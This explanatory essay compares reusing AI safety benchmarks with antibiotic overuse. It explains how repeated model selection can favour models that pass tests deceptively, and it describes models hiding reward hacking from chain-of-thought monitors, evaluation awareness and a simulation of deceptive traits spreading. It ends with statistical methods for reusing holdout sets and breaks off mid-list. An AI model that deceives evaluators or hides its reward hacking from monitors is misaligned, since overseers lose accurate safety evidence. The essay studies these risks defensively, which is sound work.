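# Antibiotic stewardship as a model for reusing an AI safety benchmark

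## Why reusing a safety test has been compared with overusing an antibiotic

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items, with a scoring rule, that AI developers use to judge whether a model behaves safely. One item might be a request for help with a crime, which the model should refuse. Another might put the model in a simulated office where it could blackmail someone. Developers run the same benchmark on many versions of a model and use the scores to decide which to keep.

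Antibiotics have been heavily reused for longer than AI safety tests have. Each dose kills the bacteria vulnerable to the drug and leaves the others to multiply, so a widely used drug tends to become less effective over the years. Hospitals have responded with antibiotic stewardship, an organised effort to use antibiotics only when patients need them and only in the amount they need.

A few writers on AI safety have noticed a resemblance between reusing a safety test and overusing an antibiotic. If a test loses effectiveness with repeated use somewhat as a drug does, then methods for keeping drugs effective might help developers keep a test useful for longer. Most of these writers were not discussing benchmark reuse, however, and anyone who wants the full argument has to piece it together from two literatures that have little overlap.

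### A benchmark in the development cycle

The literature review *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes a model's capabilities, or what it can do at its limit, from its propensities, or what it tends to do by default. A benchmark that tests whether a model can design a virus measures a capability, and a high score on it is bad news, while one that tests whether a model lies to its users measures a propensity. The comparison with antibiotics mostly concerns tests like the one for lying, which a developer wants its models to pass.

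During development, a developer trains a model and saves copies along the way, called checkpoints or snapshots. It may also train variants with different data or settings. Any version that the developer might keep, build on or release is a candidate model. The developer runs the benchmark on the candidates, then keeps some, changes some (usually by training them further) and discards the rest. That decision is called model selection. The next round starts from whatever the developer kept. The new candidates may be further-trained copies of the old ones, or may be trained on text that the old ones generated. Running the same test again on candidates that someone chose in light of its earlier results is called adaptive reuse here, and this practice has been compared with overusing an antibiotic.

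Public documents show parts of this cycle. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a long technical report, called a system card, with each release. According to the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it generally evaluates several snapshots during training and bases its final judgement of risk on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Anthropic also reuses tests from one model to the next. For Claude Opus 5, in July 2026, it ran three automated biology evaluations described in earlier cards and unchanged except for technical upkeep. On one of them, a multiple-choice virology test with images, Opus 5 scored 0.59, compared with 0.47 for Opus 4.8, 0.56 for Mythos 5 and an average of 0.221 for human experts. These tests measure capability, so their reuse is not evidence that anyone keeps a model because it passes.

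Anthropic's 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview comes closer in its discussion of what the company calls Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. If a developer trained a model directly on an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend), the model might learn to do well only on that evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges that frequent iteration against a test could have a similar effect without direct training on it, if the developer has many ways to adjust the model between attempts.

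To limit this overfitting, Anthropic uses monitoring and audits as a held-out test, which it keeps out of training and day-to-day development decisions. When they reveal a problem, staff build a small static evaluation that recreates it and test their fixes on that, using training data from a separate source. Presumably most of the overfitting then affects the small evaluation rather than the held-out test. Anthropic says that findings from monitoring and audits still influence training indirectly. It judged the risk of this kind of overfitting in Mythos Preview to be low, though it was assessing its own process.

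The danger is a false pass, in which a model passes the test without having the safety property the test exists to detect. Suppose a developer has 40 candidates, 10 of them are unsafe, and 2 of those 10 pass. The false-pass rate, the share of unsafe candidates that pass, is 20%. The developer can't tell those two from the safe candidates and takes them forward together. Whatever let the two pass may reappear in models built from them. If it does, a larger share of the next round's unsafe candidates will pass, even though the benchmark has not changed. Not every developer will look hard for false passes. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato, Noroozian and colleagues, 2025) lists misaligned incentives and the gaming of results among the systemic flaws of current benchmarking.

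### How bacteria become resistant, and what hospitals do about it

Bacteria are resistant to a drug when they can survive it and pass that ability to their offspring. Developing resistance requires no foresight. In a large population, a few random mutations happen to protect cells against a given drug. The drug kills the vulnerable cells, while the protected ones divide and pass on their protection. After enough rounds of this, protected cells make up most of the population. Selection pressure is the degree to which a drug, or a test, determines which variants persist and have successors.

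Bacteria can also pass genes to cells that are not their offspring. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, describes the role of plasmids, small rings of DNA that can move between cells and sometimes between species. A strain can therefore acquire resistance that none of its ancestors evolved.

Penicillin shows how quickly resistance can spread. Stewart (2023) reports in *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk* that researchers saw resistant infections with *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common hospital bacterium, during the early clinical trials of 1942. Hospitals got the drug for civilian patients in 1945, and within a few years most of their *S. aureus* infections were resistant. By the late 1960s, more than 80% were resistant, both in hospitals and outside them. Companies were finding new antibiotics so quickly in the 1950s that researchers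 became less interested in resistance, and their interest surged only when the discoveries slowed.

Stewardship programmes try to slow the loss of antibiotics' effectiveness. According to *How to Mitigate Community Harms of Antibacterial Resistance With Patient-Centered Care* (Modlin, 2024), even appropriate use makes a drug very slightly less effective, and overuse in the clinic remains a major contributor to resistance. A programme can require approval for antibiotics, set the length of treatment in advance and audit individual clinicians. These measures aim to prevent prescriptions that are unnecessary, or that are too broad, too narrow or too long for the infection.

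Clinicians need this kind of check because their incentives favour prescribing. Victoria University of Wellington's *We’re overdosing on antibiotics—and that’s bad news for everyone* (2026) describes them writing prescriptions in busy consultations, often before test results are available, and a prescription can reassure a worried patient. Modlin reports that resistance is among the least important factors in their decisions. During the first year of COVID-19, between 50% and 90% of patients admitted with the disease received antibiotics, although only about 7% also had a bacterial infection.

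Modlin works out whether that served the patients themselves. Treating a real bacterial infection counts for +100 and missing one for −150; a needless prescription counts for −20 and correctly holding back for +5. With a 7% chance of infection, prescribing comes out at −11.6 and holding back at −5.85. The values are subjective, as Modlin admits, but the sum leaves out any benefit to the community and still favours restraint. A developer faces a choice of roughly this shape. One more run of a benchmark gives an answer today, while the cost, a slightly less informative test, falls later and perhaps on somebody else. (Modlin writes only about medicine; the extension to developers is an inference.)

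### Where the comparison comes from

Mckernon and Shovelain (2023), in *Improving the safety of AI evals*, an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, list six risks that evaluations create. One is that a model may learn to deceive by being tested, which they compare to bacteria evolving resistance to an antibiotic. They describe a petri dish with bands of increasing drug concentration. Bacteria spread from one end until they reach a band that kills them. Eventually a mutant survives there, multiplies, and spreads as far as the next lethal band. Within a few days, they write, the colony can survive concentrations 1,000 times higher than those that would have killed the original population. A series of ever harder tests might likewise let a model learn deception step by step.

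Mckernon and Shovelain also warn that evaluations may filter for deceptive AI. The developer removes misaligned models that fail the test because they are honest about themselves, but keeps those that pass by deceiving, along with the aligned ones. They offer no biological comparison for this risk, though their petri dish fits it better than the risk they used it to illustrate. No single bacterium in the dish learns anything, and they put "learn" in quotation marks themselves. The colony changes because some cells die and others don't. A filter on candidate models works the same way. If the candidates vary and the developer keeps the ones that pass, the filter can select deceptive models even if no model understands that it is being tested.

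Mckernon and Shovelain also call evaluations a finite resource. A model can learn from a test, so a developer who uses up its tests early will find the model harder to evaluate accurately later. A benchmark can also wear out even if the developer never trains a checkpoint on its results, because the developer may use those results to choose which checkpoints to build on. Mckernon and Shovelain don't describe this second route, but their advice would suit it. They recommend against running every evaluation on every model, and they want as few evaluations as possible on models that may be misaligned. Their 2023 essay argues from analogy and reports no experiments. In it, they write that they do not expect the testing of ChatGPT to end in disaster.

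Stewart's report, written for the research group AI Impacts in the same year, compares antibiotic resistance with AI risk as policy problems. It considers how early the warnings came, how new the threat was, how far scientists agreed, how hard the prediction was, and how much feedback people got while they worked on a solution. The people who tried to head off resistance in the 1940s had much better feedback and much more scientific support than those working on AI risk. Stewart does not discuss reusing tests, so the report is not a second source for the idea, although its title suggests it might be. The report is useful for its history, some of which is discouraging. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistance in his 1945 Nobel lecture. Six years later, the United States licensed animal feed containing antibiotics because the drugs made livestock grow faster.

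Chassang (2026) compares populations of AI agents with bacterial colonies, because an agent that repeatedly meets weak safeguards can learn to get round them, and that knowledge can then spread through files, prompts or code, much as resistance spreads on plasmids. Chassang's concern is with agents already in use, however, rather than candidates that a developer is still testing. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, models a population of AI systems under a fixed alignment test. In this model, fine-tuning from a parent checkpoint (training an existing model a little further) and reusing data represent inheritance, mixing in new data represents mutation, and benchmark results that drive release and funding represent selection pressure.

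### How the parts line up

The rows below on mutation and inheritance follow Eicher, and the row on plasmids follows Chassang. The other rows come from comparing the two practices directly.

| In medicine | In safety testing | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | Safety benchmark | Partial: a drug kills by itself, while a benchmark yields only a score |
| Bacterial population | Candidate models | Partial: candidates are far fewer, and someone made each one on purpose |
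| Random mutation | Further training, new data | Partial: developers aim their changes at a goal |
| Inheritance | Building on a kept checkpoint, reusing its data | Good |
| Plasmids | Shared files, prompts and code | Loose |
| Resistance | A lasting rise in the false-pass rate, caused by the test's use | Partial: a developer can rewrite the test items |
| Prescriber | Developer | **Poor**: a prescriber wants no survivors, while a developer builds on them |
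| Patient | The model's users and the public | **Poor**: a drug cures the patient, while a test protects nobody until someone acts on the result |

The analogy is weakest where it compares the developer to a prescriber. The purpose of model selection is to choose which models survive, whereas doctors don't choose which bacteria survive or breed from them. A developer can therefore apply far stronger selection pressure than a drug exerts by accident, but can also choose not to apply it.

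Chassang points out another limit of the comparison, which is that AI agents can reason ahead. The table leaves this out because bacteria have no equivalent ability. A model that can recognise a test, a trait known as evaluation awareness, could behave well only while it is being tested. Some bacteria survive a drug by going dormant until it wears off, but they don't do this by recognising the treatment and planning around it.

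### Three rules from medicine

Popular advice about antibiotics comes down to three rules, and each has an obvious counterpart for a developer.

- **Restrict exposure.** Doctors give a drug to fewer patients and hold some drugs back. The World Health Organization, as Chassang notes, classes certain antibiotics as "reserve" drugs, for use when other treatments are inadequate. A developer would run a benchmark less often and save some tests for the end.
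- **Rotate agents.** A hospital switches between drugs on a schedule, so that bacteria resistant to one soon meet another. A developer would alternate between benchmarks.
- **Complete the course.** The patient takes every dose, even after feeling better, so that no partly resistant bacteria survive. A developer would go on testing a candidate after the first good result.

Medicine no longer accepts all of these practices in their popular form. Restriction is still the core of stewardship, though Amábile-Cuevas (2025) titled a perspective article *Antibiotic stewardship: what for?* Scheduled rotation has had mixed results in hospitals. The advice to complete the course has lost the most support. It goes back to Fleming, who feared that patients would take too little penicillin and so make their microbes resistant. Stewart still treats that warning as correct, but Modlin counts overlong treatment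 among the errors a stewardship programme should prevent, and each unneeded day of treatment puts more selection pressure on the other bacteria the patient carries.

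## What selecting on a test does to the models that remain

A safety benchmark affects later models only through what people do with the results. If a developer keeps the items private and never uses the score, running the benchmark does not wear it out, because the next model will be no better at passing than it would have been anyway. Some uses of the results put far more pressure on the models than others.

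### How a score reaches the next model

The mildest way to select on a test is to choose among finished models. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained models by different methods and chose each method's checkpoints by a different measure. For one method, they measured how closely the model matched people on which items were alike, using 750 items held out of training. For another, they measured how often the model ranked a preferred answer above a rejected one. Each time, they also recorded a measure they hadn't used for selection, which they could use to check the chosen checkpoints.

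A developer can also discard every model and keep only the recipe, meaning the data, the settings and the order of the training stages. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes how this can go wrong with monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Suppose the developer never trains a model against the monitor, but patches the problems it reveals and uses its findings to choose training methods. Those choices favour whatever kinds of misalignment the monitor misses. The recipe carries this bias into the new round of models, even though none of them descends from an old one.

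The strongest use of a test is to train a model on its scores. In its model card for Grok 4.20, xAI (2026) describes using a language model to judge how severe a bad behaviour is, then lowering the reward for attempts that show it. This is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights (the numbers that determine what it does) so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Training this way changes the model repeatedly, whereas selection uses the score only to decide whether to keep the model.

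In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) list training-data selection, repeated checkpoint selection, fine-tuning aimed at a benchmark and public leaderboards as routes by which benchmarks exert pressure. They warn against treating these practices as equivalent and decline to put them all on one scale of pressure. Selecting checkpoints, they say, is not equivalent to optimising a reward. They do say that if developers repeatedly select on a benchmark with exploitable flaws, scores may improve faster than the property the benchmark is supposed to measure.

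### Redrawing candidates until one passes

Alignment researchers have argued since 2025 over an example that shows how much the route to a passing model can matter. A developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, and 10% of them work. It also has a test that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass. A tiny change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails the test would make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

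Suppose the developer uses the test only as a filter. It picks an idea at random, trains a model and tests it once at the end. If the model fails, the developer discards it and draws another idea. Out of 1,000 models produced like this, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those pass too. Half of the 180 passing models are aligned, so filtering has raised the chance of alignment from 10% to 50%. In odds, the sum is

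odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models)

which here is 1/9 × (90% ÷ 10%) = 1, or even odds. The filter is expensive, since only 18% of models pass and the developer has to train between five and six of them, on average, to get one that does.

If the developer penalises models during training for failing the test, a misaligned model can escape the penalty through the tiny change that leaves it misaligned, and training will probably produce that change. Nearly every model then passes, so a pass carries no information and the chance of alignment stays at about 10%. The example's author admits that this figure is less certain than the 50%, which follows from arithmetic. The 10% is a guess about the path that training takes.

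The author compares two ways of finding a French speaker. Someone who stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate a sentence will mostly get translations from people who speak French. Someone who advertises the sentence in advance and offers a large prize will get translations from anyone who can look it up. The question was equally easy to cheat on in both cases, but only the advertisement gave people a reason to cheat.

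Some evidence comes from real training runs. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon on a small run, not part of any production model, in which training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Mentions of reward hacking (scoring well by taking shortcuts) fell by 61%, while signs of it in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions of reward hacking stayed roughly constant.

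Pressure of this kind doesn't always do visible harm. OpenAI accidentally let the models grading some of its training runs read the reasoning of the models they graded, and it published evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis and adds that Anthropic has made the same mistake. The result may differ from Google's run because graders that can see the reasoning don't necessarily base much of the reward on it, but that is a guess. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could eventually replace guesses like the 10%.

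### Objections to the calculation

Critics have questioned assumptions behind the 50% figure, starting with independence. The example gives each idea an independent 10% chance of working, but real ideas come from one research community, and often from one company, so they will tend to succeed or fail together. Perhaps alignment is easy and most of the ideas work, or it is hard and almost none do. The author agrees that filtering only helps when some ideas work and others don't.

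Suppose there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does, an extreme case that the published discussion does not work through. If the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned, as before. If the first fails and the second passes, the second has a 10% chance of being aligned. If the first two fail and the third passes, the third has about a 1% chance. Aligned models seldom fail, so each failure is a reason to think that none of the ideas work, and a developer who keeps trying new ideas will eventually get a pass even if none do. Anyone judging the final model therefore needs to know how many failed before it.

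Low base rates are a simpler problem, which the author also concedes. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned to just 2%. Even the original test, with its 90% accuracy, would raise it to only about 8%.

The example also assumes the developer stops at the first model that passes, whereas real developers usually want the best model among those that pass. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) examines a similar problem with a single model's responses. A system generates several responses, drops those that a safety filter rejects and returns the one with the highest reward. Some unsafe responses get through the filter, and picking the highest reward can favour them. Similarly, if misaligned models do better on capability tests, perhaps because they cut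 corners, then the most capable of the 180 passing models is more likely than not to be misaligned, even though the false-pass rate is still 10%.

Picking the model with the highest safety score can be a mistake when scores contain large errors, apart from the luck that inflates the best of many scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results that treat a score as the true quality plus an error. Picking the top scores works if extreme quality is more common than extreme error. As extreme errors become more common, it becomes useless and then harmful, so that a pickier developer ends up with worse models. A model that has stumbled on a trick for passing could get a perfect score, which would be this kind of large error. A pass mark may therefore be safer than a ranking, though these results are not specifically about safety benchmarks.

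Another researcher published a reply that went after the moral people might draw from the example, that developers should never train on a test of alignment. The formula above has two parts, and training can change both. Training on the signal usually makes the test less able to tell aligned models from misaligned ones, but it might also produce more aligned models. Suppose it ruins the test completely, so that everything passes, but makes 60% of models aligned. The developer then has a 60% chance of an aligned model, against 50% from filtering. With the example's numbers, training on the test wins whenever it raises the base rate above 50%. (These figures are illustrative; nobody has measured them.)

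The reply suggests that this is most likely to work early in training. A weak model may be unable to fake good values, so pressure at that stage might give it real ones, which might persist as it becomes more capable. Later, the same pressure might only teach it to pass the test. The reply adds that companies cannot afford to discard many large training runs, at a hypothetical $10 billion each. It favors running a good test on throwaway models to find out which training ideas produce bad ones, then dropping those ideas.

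Following that advice amounts to choosing recipes by their test results, which *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* warns about. Whether this is safe depends on why some misaligned models pass the test.

### When the false-pass rate rises

So far the test has worked as well as it did at the start. Resistance, by analogy with medicine, would mean that using the test raised its false-pass rate. The published example doesn't cover that case, but its arithmetic is easy to extend. The table keeps the same 1,000 models, 100 of them aligned, and changes only the false-pass rate.

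| False-pass rate | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Share of all models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 18% | 50% |
| 30% | 90 | 270 | 36% | 25% |
| 50% | 90 | 450 | 54% | 17% |
| 90% | 90 | 810 | 90% | 10% |

At 30%, a passing model is aligned one time in four instead of one in two. At 90%, aligned and misaligned models pass equally often, so the developer gains nothing by testing.

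The developer sees the share of models that pass, not the last column, and that share goes up as the test gets worse. A rise from 18% to 36% looks like progress, and it might be. If the false-pass rate had stayed at 10%, a 36% pass rate would mean that about a third of the models were now aligned, and a passing model would be aligned about 81% of the time. The developer can't tell from the scores whether 81% or 25% of the passing models are aligned.

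### What has to carry over between rounds

Filtering independent candidates cannot cause this kind of decline. If each new model is drawn independently at random, rejecting a thousand models does not affect the next one, and a misaligned model still has a 10% chance of passing. Bacterial resistance likewise depends on inheritance. It would never develop if the survivors left no descendants and each new infection came from a population that had never been exposed to the drug.

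Building on a kept checkpoint is the most direct form of inheritance. Take the 180 models that passed, half of them aligned, and suppose the developer makes one descendant from each that inherits both its alignment and its ability to pass. All 180 descendants pass the same test. One round of selection has raised the false-pass rate from 10% to 100%, because the developer kept only parents that passed. The chance that any one descendant is aligned is still 50%, but a developer who counted the second pass as fresh evidence would apply the formula again and get 90%.

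In this case, the descendants are as likely to be aligned as their parents were, which is five times as likely as a randomly drawn model. But the developer can no longer use this test on this family of models, though it would still work on an unrelated family. A different test might still work on these models.

Reusing a test can make it less informative even if descendants only partly inherit their parents' ability to pass it. If 90% of the aligned parents' descendants pass, and 70% of the misaligned parents' descendants do, a second pass raises the chance of alignment from 50% to only 56%.

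Recipes can carry the trait as well. Suppose each idea on the developer's list is a recipe that produces either aligned or misaligned models, and three models trained from one recipe all pass. If every bad recipe yields a model that passes 10% of the time, three passes make it about 99% certain that the recipe is good. But the same overall false-pass rate could arise if one bad recipe in ten yields models that always pass. Then the chance that the recipe is good is about 45% after three passes, slightly lower than after one, because good recipes occasionally fail and the deceptive ones never do. (These numbers again extend the published example.) Training throwaway models to find the bad recipes works well in the first case, but in the second it removes only the bad recipes whose models fail and leaves those whose models always pass.

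Real candidates may be more closely related than developers assume. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported in an informal research update that most of the safety-relevant properties it examined in Gemini seemed to come from the combination of two early training stages: pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning, which comes later, seemed to matter less. The finding concerns one family of models and may not hold for others. If it does, ten candidates that differ only in their later training are closely related, and a developer learns much less from testing them than from testing ten independent models.

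Exact copying can use up a test, but new kinds of failure arise only if the descendants vary. Further training will make some of the aligned models worse, and the test will detect only some of these changes. The developer removes the faults that the test detects, but the rest pass into the next round, where they can accumulate.

### A simulated population

Eicher simulated a process like this by putting populations of imaginary models through many rounds of testing. Each model is a set of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers: a true value, which is how good or bad its effect on the world would be, and an alignment signal, which is how good it looks on the test. A belief with a negative value and a positive signal counts as deceptive, although nothing in the simulation intends to deceive anyone.

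The test is a fixed set of questions. Each question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the score averages the signals of those beliefs. True value has no effect on the score. A model's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to e^(βF), where F is its score and β sets how strongly the process favours high scorers. At β = 0 every model has an equal chance. At β = 15, a model that scores 0.1 higher than another is about four and a half times as likely to reproduce. In the simplest runs each child is an exact copy of its parent. In other runs, mutation replaces some of the child's beliefs with others drawn at random from a common pool.

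Eicher first drew beliefs from a single bell-shaped distribution and varied ρ, the correlation between value and signal. The expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π, which is 25% when ρ is 0 and 0% when ρ is 1. With ρ at 0, the deceptive share rose to about 35% on average over 50 runs, because selection removes beliefs that look bad on the test and deceptive beliefs by definition look good. With ρ at 1, it ended at 0%.

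The more striking result came from beliefs drawn in three clusters. Benign beliefs had high value and a high signal, neutral beliefs had a little of each, and deceptive beliefs had a strongly negative value with the same high signal as the benign ones. When the deceptive cluster made up 10% of the pool, deceptive beliefs made up 31.8% of the final population. This doesn't show that selection tripled the amount of deception, because the 10% counts only the deceptive cluster, while the 31.8% counts every belief with a negative value and a positive signal, whichever cluster it came from. The neutral cluster's average value is barely above zero, so some of its beliefs probably counted as deceptive from the start. When the deceptive cluster started at 50%, the share rose much less, to 55.3%.

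Stronger selection made little difference in these runs. As β went from 1 to 15, the final true value stayed between −0.048 and −0.080. Without mutation, selection can only change the proportions of what was already in the first generation, and Eicher attributes most of the change to chance and starting conditions.

With mutation, the average test score at β = 15 reached 0.962, compared with 0.698 without it. Mutation gave selection new variation to act on, and selection raised test scores without raising true value. In the runs with mutation, true value fell slightly, from −0.058 under weak selection to −0.083 under strong selection.

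Eicher then compared some remedies with an unchanged baseline. Changing the test during the simulation, by aiming new questions at common deceptive beliefs, lowered true value by 0.060 and did not significantly change test scores. Improving the evaluator, simulated as a gradual rise in the correlation between signal and value, cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points and lowered test scores by 0.101. It also raised true value by 0.048, but this gain fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

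A run that combined both remedies did better than either alone. True value rose by 0.122, the deceptive share fell by 8.7 points and scores barely moved. The remedies' separate effects on true value roughly cancel out when added, so the combined gain was larger than their sum. But the combined run also included mutation, and Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs. Mutation may have produced some of the gain by supplying better beliefs for the improved evaluator to select.

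The simulation has other limits, several of which Eicher acknowledges. It treats beliefs as separate items that add up, keeps their values fixed in nearly all the runs, and makes every evaluator the same. The starting mix of beliefs is invented, and the results depend heavily on it. The benign and deceptive clusters have the same average signal, so the original test had almost no chance of telling them apart. A real safety benchmark presumably does better, at least at first. The improved evaluator is also partly an assumption, because raising the correlation is easy in a program but hard in a real test. The simulation makes a good case that inheritance and variation can drive test scores away from true value. It can't show how fast this would happen to a real benchmark, or whether it would happen at all with a few dozen candidates.

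Ulurmak and Kurban distinguish a symptom, such as scores bunching together at the top, from an association between that symptom and repeated selection. An experiment that changes the amount of selection and measures both the score and the real target is stronger evidence than either, and an account of the mechanism that survives competing tests is the strongest. They argue that only the last two justify saying that selection caused the problem. Eicher's work is an experiment of this kind, but on imaginary models. For a real benchmark, a researcher could start two families of models from the same checkpoint, choose the parents in one by test score and in the other at random, and compare their false-pass rates after several rounds. The researcher would need a way to tell which models were unsafe without relying on the benchmark.

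## How often one hidden test can be consulted

Reusing a test can mislead a developer even when no candidate inherits anything from another and every item stays secret. Scores depend partly on luck, so a developer who picks the highest-scoring candidate is selecting partly for luck. If the developer also uses each score to design the next candidate, the candidates can end up fitting the particular items in the test. Statisticians have worked out how many items a test needs to stay reliable under a given amount of this kind of reuse.

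### Luck in the best score

Suppose 20 candidates are equally safe, and each would respond safely to 90% of all prompts of the kind the test contains. The developer gives each a 1,000-item test. By chance, some will pass slightly more than 900 items and others slightly fewer. The standard error of each score is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. If the candidates' errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be, on average, about 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The highest score will therefore average about 91.8%, or 1.8 points too high.

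All the candidates in this example are equally safe, so the choice does no harm, but the score is still misleading. If the developer requires 92% for release, each candidate has about a 2% chance of reaching it by luck, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 30%.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says that a test set should ideally stay in a "vault" until the analysis is finished. A developer who has already consulted the test set can rescore the winner on fresh items, where its expected score falls back to 90%.

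Real candidates tend to fail on the same items, which reduces the error from picking the highest scorer. If all 20 failed on exactly the same items, they would all get the same score and picking the highest would add no error. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured this overlap for 66 models on ImageNet, a benchmark in which models identify what a photograph shows. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes had been independent. If the 20 candidates' errors were correlated to about that degree, the best candidate would score roughly 1.1 points too high instead of 1.8, though this figure is an extrapolation from ImageNet. However, similar candidates may also share an inherited false pass, which a more accurate score would not reveal.

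### How many items a fixed list of candidates needs

Suppose the developer draws up the full list of candidates before running the test. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how often a score can be far from the truth. For one candidate and n items,

chance that the score is off by more than ε ≤ 2e^(−2ε²n)

where an ε of 0.02 means two percentage points. With k candidates, the chance that at least one score is off by that much is no larger than the k separate chances added together. This step is called the union bound, and it holds whether or not the candidates make similar mistakes. The limit becomes 2ke^(−2ε²n), the form in which Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, state it. If the developer will accept a probability δ of being wrong about any candidate, solving for n gives

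n ≥ ln(2k/δ) ÷ 2ε²

For an error of two points and 95% confidence, ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.05.

| Candidates fixed in advance | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4,600 |
| 20 | 8,400 |
| 1,000 | 13,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 21,900 |

Testing more candidates requires few extra items, because the number of items grows only with the logarithm of k. Halving the permitted error to one point, however, quadruples the number of items required, to about 53,000 for a thousand candidates.

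The formula is conservative because it must cover every possible true pass rate. On the 50,000 ImageNet images, it guarantees scores accurate to within one point for only about 550 models. Mania and colleagues used exact probabilities for models that are right 75.6% of the time and got 257,397. Accounting for the models' similarity raised the number about fourfold.

Two assumptions matter more than this slack. The first is that the items are drawn independently from a larger population of similar items. A safety benchmark with 5,000 prompts written from 50 templates may carry much less information than 5,000 independent prompts would. The second is that nobody used an earlier score to choose a candidate.

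### Why adaptive reuse breaks the calculation

Under adaptive reuse, each new candidate depends on the test items through the earlier scores, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to its score.

The formula can be corrected by counting every candidate that the developer might have submitted. A score on an n-item test can take n + 1 values, so there are (n + 1)^19 possible histories after 19 scores. Each history could have led the developer to a different 20th candidate, and the union bound has to cover all of them. For 20 candidates, with the same error and confidence as before, this method gives the following test sizes.

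| What the developer learns from each run | Possible candidates to cover | Items that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until all 20 have run | 20 | 8,400 |
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 20 | 8,400 |
| Pass or fail, continuing after a pass | About 1 million | 21,900 |
| The exact score | About (n + 1)^19 | 304,000 |

Redrawing candidates until one passes, as in the second row, needs no larger a test than a fixed list does, provided that the developer learns nothing except pass or fail. A developer who stops at the first pass reaches a 20th candidate only after 19 failures in a row. They could therefore have written down in advance what to try after each failure, which would be a fixed list. Most developers learn far more than pass or fail, because they read the responses that failed.

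These sizes are sufficient, and a smaller test will often do. But an attacker can exploit exact scores. Blum and Hardt describe an attack on a competition that hides the correct yes-or-no labels and reports each entry's score. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that got more than half right, and combines them by majority vote, which adds up their small advantages. The combined entry scores well, but it would still be right only half the time on new questions. After k submissions to a test with n questions, the score can be wrong by an amount on the order of √(k/n), compared with √((log k)/n) if the submissions were fixed in advance.

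An analyst can do the same thing by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst trying to predict a label from 10,000 attributes. All the data were random noise, so no method could be right more than 50% of the time. The analyst had 10,000 records for training and another 10,000 as a holdout (statisticians' term for a held-out test). She looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in the training data, kept those that the holdout confirmed, and built a classifier from the 500 strongest. When she measured the classifier on the same holdout, its accuracy was above 63%.

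### Two methods that ration feedback

Both examples depend on each answer from the test revealing a little about its items. In 2015, two overlapping groups of researchers published methods for revealing less.

Dwork and colleagues call theirs a reusable holdout. The analyst can do anything with the training data but can reach the holdout only through a program, Thresholdout. Before starting, someone sets a threshold (say, four points) and a budget. For each question, such as how accurate a given classifier is, the program goes through these steps:

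1. It computes the answer on the training data and on the holdout.
2. It checks whether the two differ by more than the threshold, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
3. If they don't, it returns the training answer. The analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
4. If they do, it returns the holdout answer with some noise added, and takes one unit from the budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

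A developer could use development items in place of the training data. Suppose a candidate passes 94% of the development items and 92% of the hidden ones. The program returns 94%, and the developer learns almost nothing about the hidden items. If the candidate passes only 81% of the hidden items, the program returns something close to 81% and charges the budget. (This application to safety tests is an inference, and it requires development items and hidden items from the same source. Otherwise the two scores will differ for reasons unrelated to overfitting, and the budget will soon be gone.)

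The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any member. If no single item has much effect on the answers, the answers can't help anyone tailor a model to those items. Adding noise lets the number of questions grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. When Dwork and colleagues repeated their simulation with Thresholdout, the analyst no longer overfitted to the holdout. In a second simulation, where 20 attributes did predict the label, she still found a good classifier. Both runs used less noise than the proof requires, so the theorem does not strictly cover them.

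The Ladder, by Blum and Hardt, is simpler and needs no training data. They designed it for competitions, where the organiser mainly has to keep track of the best result so far. The organiser picks a step size, say one point, and treats every submission the same way:

1. Compute its score on the hidden test.
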